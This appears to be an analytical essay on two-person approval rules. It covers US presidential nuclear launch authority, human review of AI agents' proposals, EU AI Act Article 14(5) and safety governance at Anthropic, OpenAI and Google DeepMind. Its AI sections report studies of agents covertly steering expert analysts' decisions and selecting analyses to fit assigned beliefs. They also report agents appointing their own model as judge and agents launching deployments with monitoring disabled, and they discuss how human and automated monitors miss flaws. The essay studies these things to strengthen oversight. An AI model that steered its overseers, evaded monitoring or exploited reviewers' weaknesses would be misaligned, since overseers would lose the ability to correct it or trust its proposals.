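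The bill defines a first strike as any nuclear attack launched before the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. Taken literally, this definition would also forbid the president to launch while enemy missiles were still in the air, which the Peters bill explicitly allows. Both bills rely on two presidential appointees to confirm that a nuclear attack has occurred, so a false or mistaken confirmation would let the president avoid the check.

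Blair thought a declaration of war was a good step but worried that, in a war lasting years, a president might make an ill-conceived decision to use nuclear weapons long after Congress had voted. The requirement for express authorisation partly meets this objection. But if Congress authorised nuclear strikes in general terms at the start of a war, the president could still decide alone when to launch them.

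Steven Andreasen, a former National Security Council official, and Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's first national security adviser, called in the Los Angeles Times (2026) for a law requiring the president to obtain authorisation from Congress, or at least consult its leaders, before a first strike. They would allow exceptions for a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. Consultation would give nobody a veto, but people outside the administration would learn what the president was planning, and some might object publicly before he acted.

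The table compares the designs. "First strike only" means that the president could still retaliate alone.

| Design | Who chooses the second signatory? | Can the president dismiss them? | What would they know? | How long would they have? | Would they fall with him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary and attorney general | The president, with Senate approval | Yes | The military plan and legal advice | No fixed limit; first strike only | Probably, as members of his cabinet |
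| Defense secretary alone (Peters bill) | The president, with Senate approval | Yes | The military plan and legal advice | No minimum; certificate within seven days before a first strike | Probably |
| Vice president and Speaker | Voters choose the vice president on the president's ticket; the House elects the Speaker | No | The same Pentagon briefing as the president | About 10 minutes under attack; longer for a first strike | No; the vice president would replace him |
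| Secretaries of state and defense | The president, with Senate approval | Yes | Diplomacy and military plans, plus the briefing | About 10 minutes under attack; longer for a first strike | Probably |
| Designated outsider | Depends on the office; Pifer leaves the method open | No, for the offices he suggests | Regular briefings and a copy of the options | No fixed limit; first strike only | No |
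| Vote in Congress | Voters | No | What the administration and committees tell members | Probably days; first strike only | No, though his party may lose seats |
| Consultation with congressional leaders | Their colleagues in Congress | No | What the president tells them | No fixed limit; first strike only | No, and they have no veto |

The cabinet officials would know the most about a planned strike, but they are the easiest to replace and have the most to lose if the president falls from power. Of the designs with a real veto, the one using the vice president and Speaker seems the best compromise, because they could follow the same briefing as the president and he could not dismiss either. They would be less independent when his party controlled the House.

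### The commander-in-chief objection

Opponents argue that a law requiring someone else's agreement would take away part of the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Singh sets out the historical case for this view. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, gave Congress power to make rules for the armed forces and to direct their operations. In 1787 the drafters of the Constitution kept the first power but dropped the second. This suggests that Congress can decide which weapons to buy but cannot tell the president how to use them.

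Supporters of the bills rely on other parts of the Constitution. Congress alone can declare war, and a nuclear first strike would almost certainly start or transform one. Congress can also regulate the armed forces and refuse to fund them. Under a 1952 Supreme Court opinion that courts still follow, a president's legal position is weakest when he defies a statute. The more modest argument in Peters's summary is that the Constitution does not define the commander-in-chief's powers, which leaves room for Congress to act.

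Singh quotes a 2017 Congressional Research Service memorandum that found no clear answer on whether Congress could limit the use of weapons already in the arsenal. Courts have often refused to settle disputes between presidents and Congress over war, so the question may never be resolved.

The objection is stronger against some designs than others. The attorney general already advises the president on the law, and Betts and Waxman defend certification as a way to ensure that his commands are properly carried out. Certification also avoids the need to define in legislation when he may start a nuclear war alone. Giving a veto to the Speaker or the chief justice is harder to defend, because it gives a legislator or a judge a role in a military command. Gronlund would reply that neither could order an attack, only veto one ordered by the president.

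A president could avoid the dispute by adopting a second signature voluntarily, as Betts and Waxman would prefer. Gronlund expects later presidents would find it politically difficult to return to the old system. But a voluntary rule is weakest against the leader it is most needed to restrain, because presidents can usually cancel their own orders. A president who wanted to strike first could try to revoke the requirement that same morning.

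### Speed and survival

Most proposals do not require a second signature for retaliation, because a signatory who hesitated during an attack might let enemy missiles destroy American missiles in their silos.

The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in a blog post that speed matters less than it used to. Communications are better, and an enemy cannot destroy American submarines hidden on patrol. If a signatory refused to launch on a warning, the president could still retaliate from the submarines after the first explosions proved the attack was real. The United States might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but it would not start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

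Signatories may also be unreachable. If each of two signatories were independently out of contact in 10% of crises, at least one would be missing in 19%. Gronlund suggests that the procedure could revert to the present one when the signatories cannot be reached. This would prevent paralysis, but a president who expected a refusal would have a reason to make sure that nobody found them. Somebody other than the president should therefore decide whether a signatory is unreachable.

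The two-veto arrangement could still work if the president were killed. The vice president would take command, and the vetoes would be held by the next two people in line, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. After a surprise attack on Washington, however, several of these people might be dead, and the survivors might disagree about who was still alive and in charge.

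The exemption for retaliation also has a weakness, because a president can claim that an attack is under way or about to begin. Andreasen and Lake would exempt strikes to defeat an imminent nuclear attack, but imminence is a matter of judgement. A president who wants to avoid a refusal has an incentive to call an attack imminent on weak evidence. The second signatory would therefore need to confirm the emergency as well as the order.

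### Deterrence and deadlock

American presidents have never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. They want enemies to fear a nuclear response to a large conventional, chemical or biological attack, and allies to feel protected enough not to build their own nuclear weapons. Singh argues that requiring a vote in Congress would badly weaken this threat. The House might authorise a strike while the Senate refused, and an enemy watching the debate might attack before it ended.

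He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, Baker could not credibly have said this unless Congress had openly authorised a nuclear response in advance. But the administration had already privately ruled out using nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about whether the warning deterred Iraq. The bill would therefore make bluffing harder, but it is less clear how much safety the United States would lose.

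A small group that can decide in private would weaken the threat less, because an enemy could not watch the vice president and the Speaker vote and would have to allow that they might agree. Singh himself concludes that the present system is hard to reconcile with the Constitution, and favours requiring agreement within the executive branch, from the defense secretary and the attorney general. Whitlark (2019) is more sceptical, and begins with "In a Word, No" in answering the essay's headline question of whether presidential command over a nuclear launch should have limits.

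Deadlock is most dangerous when inaction could be disastrous. If two officials each independently refused 5% of justified retaliatory strikes, together they would block about 10%. An enemy would be foolish to gamble on a 10% chance of escaping retaliation, but the risk is a good reason to apply the rule only to first strikes. When nobody is attacking, deadlock normally leaves the president to use conventional weapons or wait, and both are usually much easier to correct than a nuclear strike.

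The case for sole presidential authority also rests on history. No president has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and Singh points out that this record does not suggest recklessness. It is weaker evidence about how a president would act when his or her own position is at stake, because few presidents have been in that situation.

### The debate in 2026

The war with Iran gave these arguments new urgency. In March 2026, Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* urged Congress to pass the Markey–Lieu bill. When readers objected that Trump would ignore it, Sirota replied that the bill was also for military leaders, who could demand proof that Congress had authorised a strike. Because the missiles already exist, the bill's ban on spending could not physically stop a launch, but it could make the order plainly unlawful, so that officers would have to refuse it.

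After Trump threatened on 7 April that a civilisation would die, Andreasen and Lake wrote that one of those officers might refuse, but a determined president could dismiss anyone who stood in his way. They also wanted Congress involved so that the president could not consult only "yes" men and women in his own administration.

In late October, organisers from three campaign groups circulated a statement to Congress about what they called Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran after the midterm elections. Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) reported more than 70 signatory organisations by 28 October, and Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported over 200 two days later. The signatures show how widely campaigners shared the fear, but they are not evidence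 that Trump was planning a strike.

Congress's votes on the conventional war suggest how well its members would serve as second signatories. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that both chambers passed a resolution in June directing Trump to end the war, and he ignored it. It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, and administrations of both parties have argued that such resolutions cannot bind him. After the June vote, Trump confronted Republican senators at a lunch that CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* calls testy, and a separate measure then failed when several of them changed their votes.

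On 19 November the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 votes to 48, although voters had just punished Republicans for the war. Senator Bill Cassidy voted against it. He had lost his party's primary to an opponent Trump endorsed before he supported the June resolution, so he had no nomination to protect in either vote. Senators have not become willing to refuse Trump just because he cannot dismiss them.

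None of the nuclear bills has come close to a vote. The Senate version of the Markey–Lieu bill was still with the Foreign Relations Committee in July 2026 (PolicySoup, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*), and the House version was still with two committees in May (WTFVote, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*). The Peters bill had made no progress as of June (LegiPlex, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*). All three will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January.

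Support for the Markey–Lieu bill also seems to have shrunk. It had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate by February 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, compared with 81 and 13 for the 2017 version. But interest extends beyond Trump's presidencies. In 2021, House Democrats asked Joe Biden, a fellow Democrat, to share his launch authority, according to The Blaze.

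Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48* gives them 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 32 in the House. Attaching a restriction to a defence or spending bill might work better, since Trump could not veto the restriction without also rejecting the money. Markey and Peters have both tried this with annual defence bills, and Senator Tim Kaine said in November that Democrats were considering using funding legislation against the war itself.

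## Human approval of what an AI system proposes

Proposals to require a second person's agreement to nuclear launch orders assume that the president decides first and then asks for that agreement. In many organisations, an AI system now collects the evidence, compares the options and drafts a recommendation, which a human then approves or refuses.

A human who approves an AI system's proposals has the same formal power as before but knows less about what she is signing. In the earlier model of real authority, the subordinate's recommendations settled 72% of decisions. If an AI system has the facts 95% of the time and sends its overseer so many proposals that she can investigate only 2% of them, its recommendations will settle about 93% of decisions.

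Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that people who use its coding agent decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. The agent's decisions can include which data to use and what to measure, and those choices may determine whether a proposal looks good.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. AI companies now mostly automate even the checking done afterwards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. The report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, including doing the work, reviewing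 it and making decisions about it. Decision-making has been transferred the least so far, and senior people still make the most consequential decisions.

### An experiment with 50 analysts

Apollo's report cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly favoured. The original study is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published on 27 October 2026.

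Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study that recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without it. Each had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand an advice programme for its members.

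The analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, which comparison to make, which farms to include and how to weight the data. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains that they could, for example, measure productivity by the harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. The researchers used a coin toss to decide which option the agent would favour, and did not tell the analysts. They instructed the agent to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence contradicted it.

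The share of analysts who chose the agent's option ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Without any influence from the agent, they would have chosen its option about half the time. If an analyst either followed the agent or ignored it completely, an average of 86% means that analysts followed it in 72% of decisions and matched it by chance in half of the other 28%.

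Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Few analysts seem to have noticed how much the agent influenced them. When explaining their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

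However, the 86% does not measure how often people approve bad proposals without scrutiny, because both options were reasonable. The researchers also strengthened the agent's preferences and tested only one task. The agent may even have helped. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 who did not, but those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak.

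The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With only 50 analysts, this difference could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the agent's smaller influence to the fact that analysts could compare their results with a threshold the cooperative had set for the improvement in productivity. This suggests that organisations should set such thresholds before an AI system starts work. But a threshold gives only partial protection, because the agent influenced the earlier choices that helped determine those results.

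### Do reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which tested something closer to rubber-stamping, observed 36 people overseeing AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. A record of a reviewer's activity is therefore poor evidence that she checked the right thing.

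Earlier research is more mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. But in a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

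*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts working in their own field found only weak evidence of bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

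If that is right, professional reviewers should do better than the worst experiments suggest. Anthropic's analysts were also experts, but they faced choices with no clearly correct answer and could defer to the agent without penalty. Even when there is a correct answer, expertise doesn't always protect people. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

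People may also accept a proposal and correct it later. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which software developers readily accepted an AI system's suggestions but ultimately kept only 52% of them. Later correction is useful for code but impossible for a missile launch.

People who only occasionally ignore an AI agent's recommendations avoid only some of the harm from relying on it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated shoppers whose AI agents had weaknesses that sellers and a shopping platform could exploit. Shoppers who ignored their agent and chose the best product themselves 30% of the time avoided 34% of the harm. Those who did so 10% of the time avoided 9%.

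### Two reviewers who consult the same model

Suppose two reviewers consult the same AI system. Each adopts its view in a share f of cases, chosen independently, and otherwise judges for herself. Suppose also that the system and an unaided reviewer each wrongly approve bad actions with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The correlation between the two reviewers' errors is then

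ρ = f²

because the system's mistake affects both of them only when both follow it. Putting this into the earlier formula, p² + ρp(1 − p), gives the probability that both approve a bad action. The table shows the results when p is 10%.

| How often each reviewer follows the system | Correlation (ρ) | Bad actions both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 72% of the time | 0.52 | 5.7% |
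| 90% of the time | 0.81 | 8.3% |
| Always | 1 | 10% |

If both reviewers always follow the system, the second adds no protection beyond the first. If they follow it 72% of the time, the rate estimated from Anthropic's experiment, they approve nearly six times as many bad actions as independent reviewers would.

These figures assume that the system sometimes warns against the action. When the system proposes the action, it has endorsed every bad proposal the reviewers see. A reviewer who follows it 72% of the time will then approve about 75% of bad proposals, and two such reviewers will both approve about 56%. The second reviewer still helps if the two follow the system in different cases, but she adds very little if the same argument persuades them both.

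People who read the same AI advice may reach more similar judgements. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four people proves little, but a manager might wrongly treat the closer ratings as stronger confirmation. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns of a "hivemind effect", in which reviewers' opinions converge even though humans remain involved.

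AI systems can also influence who does the checking. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found that AI agents asked to design an evaluation preferred to appoint their own model as the judge. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes how errors could compound: an AI system links a code change to the wrong problem, the programmer approves the link without checking it, and another system then assigns reviewers with the wrong expertise. Such a mistake could produce an unsuitable signatory even if the initiator never looked for a compliant one.

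One remedy is to have each reviewer record a judgement before seeing the system's answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anthropic's results suggest that the benefit may be modest. If the coin toss made the agent disagree with about half of the preferences that analysts had already stated, as it should have, those analysts still ended up with the agent's option about 77% of the time.

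Research on the oversight of AI has mostly tested people one at a time, and direct comparisons of one reviewer with two seem to be rare or missing. A breast-cancer screening trial in Stockholm, published in 2023, made a related comparison. Among 55,581 women, one radiologist and an AI system together detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. The radiologists and the AI system read the images separately, and either could send a case for discussion, so the trial supports getting an independent second opinion, even from a machine. It doesn't show what a second human adds when both people are reviewing an AI system's proposal.

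### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as automatic passport gates.

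The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if two verifications are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the main uses of the technology. A government can therefore remove the second check in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The rule also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left Article 14 unchanged. The duties for the group that includes remote biometric identification now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

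The word "separately" is the most useful part of Article 14(5), because it should rule out the kind of check in which one nurse tells another what to expect. But the Act does not require the two people to have separate interests. Under its explanatory text, they may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries can be a sufficient record of their checks.

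Two reviewers' errors may be correlated even if they never speak to each other. A face-recognition system searches a database for the most similar face, so its wrong matches often look very like the person in the image. Both reviewers then have to notice the same small differences. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on candidate lists from an Australian passport system. Participants made errors in more than half of the searches for adult faces, and passport officers did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so the requirement for competence may matter as much as the number of reviewers.

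In a 2018 study of pairs of photographs, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that combining the judgements of one facial examiner and the best algorithm was more accurate than combining those of two examiners. The examiner and the algorithm judged independently, whereas reviewers under Article 14(5) may see the system's match before they start and so lose some of this benefit.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

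Commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not require a second person to approve their use. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement, and neither is a treaty. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argued that agreements still had to turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards.

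A president with sole authority already satisfies the principle of human approval, because one human makes the decision. A US law of December 2024 adds that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This helps preserve the role of the officers who turn the keys, but gives no one a veto over the president.

The 2022 US nuclear policy went further and promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out. The first part matters because an AI system could influence the decision without the power to launch, for example by combining satellite and radar data, estimating what the enemy intends or drafting the strike options. But an officer who passes on the system's assessment unchanged still counts as a human in the loop.

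Shared advice would also weaken the proposals for a second signature. The vice president and the Speaker, for example, would receive the same Pentagon briefing as the president. If one AI system produced that briefing, its mistake could mislead all three, and they would have about ten minutes to notice. Using a single AI system to combine satellite and radar data would create a new way for both checks to fail at once.

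### Deadlines, ownership and blame

The person who asks an AI system for a proposal may need a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs and asked them to analyse the same data, in fields from political science to biology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. They tried different analyses and tended to select those that fitted their assigned beliefs. An initiator whose job is at risk could deliberately run an agent many times and submit only the most favourable report.

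Other evidence is a little more reassuring. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) planted a belief in the instructions of two agents and ran each 20 times. The estimates barely changed, but one agent stretched its conclusions, for example by choosing a looser test than its own plan required. A reviewer might catch this by comparing the conclusions with the plan and the numbers, but could be misled by reading the conclusions alone. She would also need to know how many times the initiator had run the agent. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that a question's framing affected how agents analysed identical data, and noted that organisations rarely record the beliefs that guide an agent's choices.

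The reviewer may have a personal stake too, and adding a second reviewer can give both of them less reason to check carefully. Suppose a careful check would delay a project and lose the first reviewer goodwill that she values at 5. There is a 10% chance that the proposal is bad and, if it is, a 30% chance that somebody will trace the harm to her, which would be a loss of 100. Her average loss from skipping the check is therefore 3, which is less than 5, so she skips it. If a second reviewer would take half the blame, the average loss from skipping falls to 1.5 for each of them.

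Checking a proposal becomes more disruptive as a deadline approaches. It is worse when the reviewer owns the project, because she loses something if she finds a flaw and may prefer not to know. People also tend to notice who caused a delay, while the harm from a bad approval may appear months later, when it is harder to tell who was responsible.

AI agents add to this pressure because they work quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A reviewer who takes an afternoon to read a file may hold up a large number of agents, and her employer may see her as a bottleneck. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

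Better records would give reviewers more reason to check what they approve. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. If records raised the chance of tracing the harm from 30% to 60%, a lone reviewer would face an expected loss of 6 for skipping the check, so she would do the check. Two reviewers who split the blame would each still face only 3, so each should be fully responsible for her own approval. But heavier blame may also make reviewers refuse sound proposals, which would increase the pressure to remove the reviewers.

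### Apollo's proposed measures

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a standard for what AI companies disclose about handoff. Three of their proposed measures concern authorisation. Companies would list their non-delegable decisions, which they reserve for humans however capable their AI systems are. They would also report how often humans override deliberately flawed proposals, and describe any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision.

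A list of the decisions a company reserves for human approval would let outsiders see whether it had reserved any, and check its conduct against the list. The report's examples include large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns of AI agents. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but did not say which.

A list of the decisions reserved for humans would reveal little about how humans reach them. An agent that chooses the evidence and drafts the options has a lot of influence over a decision, even if only a human may sign it. Agents might also make many small choices that together commit the company to something it would have reserved for humans. The report partly addresses this with a separate measure of how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without approval.

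Unlike the 86% experiment, the test with flawed proposals would measure rubber-stamping directly. American airport security and clinical laboratories already use similar tests. Airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons projected onto their X-ray displays, and laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. Apollo has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but it says nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after them.

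Companies that run such a test should also report how many sound proposals humans refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would override 100% of the flawed ones. Consequential decisions are rare, which limits the size of the test. If reviewers override all five flawed proposals in a year, their true override rate could still be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was at least 95% would take 59 flawed proposals, all overridden, and reviewers who saw that many would probably start looking for them. The report itself warns that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably be too favourable.

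Where a company requires two approvals, it should also report how often both reviewers miss the same flaw. Comparing that figure with each reviewer's own miss rate would show how closely their errors are correlated. The test should also include proposals that the reviewers have a reason to want, because someone who overrides a flawed plan for another team's project may not override one that would save her own.

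Reports of crossed limits would show whether a company's technical restrictions work only if somebody notices the violations. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, so a year without reports might mean only that the company had missed violations. A company also wouldn't have to report a reserved decision that an AI system had effectively made and a human had signed without reading.

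## Approval inside AI companies

Reserving a decision for humans does not settle which humans make it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether to continue training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time), use it inside the company or release it. Most of the people who make these decisions work for the chief executive, and many also own shares whose value may depend on what they decide.

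### Who has to agree

Anthropic has something close to a two-person rule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, staff write a risk report every three to six months and ask colleagues to criticise it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and whether the training and releases that depend on it can go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

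The board and the Trust must both approve a report in advance if it relies heavily on the marginal risk argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. But Amodei and the officer have a lot of influence over whether a report relies on this argument. They could avoid the extra approvals by concluding that the risk is acceptable in absolute terms.

The rule is looser for internal use. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The officer is supposed to approve relevant deployment decisions, so someone may have checked the model before then, but outsiders would learn of the risks late.

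The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee with no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal, so Amodei could presumably replace one who refused approval. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan from October 2024, were both co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder is harder to remove than an ordinary employee, but has more to lose if the company does badly.

The two signatories can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be right, but Anthropic removed the commitment before it had forced the company to stop.

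At OpenAI, the second body only advises. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards for dangerous models, and the leadership accepts or rejects them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also advises on whether a model is safe enough to release. The leadership, meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designates, also appoints the group's members. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing a new version.

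OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees these decisions. Altman sat on it from its creation in May 2024 until that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 confirmed that the committee could halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. Altman cannot dismiss Kolter on his own authority, because the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI appoints the company's directors.

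Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to the "appropriate" corporate governance function. An earlier version named three internal councils. Google employees sit on these councils, and no outsider has a veto.

| Company | Who decides? | Who else can block the decision? | Who can remove those people? |
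|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive could presumably remove the officer; the Trust can remove most directors |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or somebody he designates | The board's safety committee | The non-profit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Google's senior management | Alphabet's board and controlling shareholders |

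AI companies also use two-person rules for more routine purposes. Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 to require more than one person to authorise access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Like the two keys in a missile silo, this requirement protects against a rogue employee but does little to restrain the person in charge.

### Shares, rivals and jobs

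On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs to sell shares to the public. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gives the company's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion. Each of the seven co-founders held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

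Each $1 change in the share price is worth about $245 million to Amodei and $242 million to Kaplan. If refusing a release lowered the price by $10, each would lose about $2.4 billion on paper. A co-founder serving as second signatory would therefore have almost the same financial reason to approve the release as the chief executive, even without a side deal.

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens this motive. Shareholders also have a reason to avoid disasters, since a catastrophic release would probably ruin the company. But they can lose only what their shares are worth, and the harm to everyone else could be far greater.

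Competitive pressure may influence signatories more than personal wealth does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors. A signatory who blocked that work would threaten the company's business plan, and with it her colleagues' jobs and her own.

Altman has long said that he owns no shares in OpenAI. His stake is his job, his reputation and his investments in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. But his staff do own shares, and in October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of them. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had dissolved its Preparedness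 team, which monitored catastrophic risks. Other groups took over the team's work, so its dissolution does not prove that OpenAI does less of that work.

Google DeepMind staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet earns money from advertising and other businesses as well as AI, so delaying one model should affect the staff's wealth less than it would if the company sold only AI.

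### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

On paper, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed to refuse than anyone in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors, so Amodei cannot replace a trustee who refuses him.

But the Trust's power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it cannot itself dismiss Amodei and would have to elect directors willing to do so. It also has no veto over most releases and learns of them after the decision. An April 2026 change to the scaling policy lets it ask for an outside review of a risk report, which may give it better information but doesn't let it stop anything.

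A company owned by the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each continuing founder will have one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority is enough, four people can decide most shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If so, its members might not recognise a dangerous release even if they had the power to refuse it.

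### OpenAI in November 2023

Nobody knows how the Trust would fare in a conflict with Amodei, but OpenAI's board has already had one with Altman. In November 2023 the board had complete formal power over him, because it governed the non-profit that controlled the company and shareholders could not remove its members. The six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

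On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article, quotes the board's explanation that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no examples.

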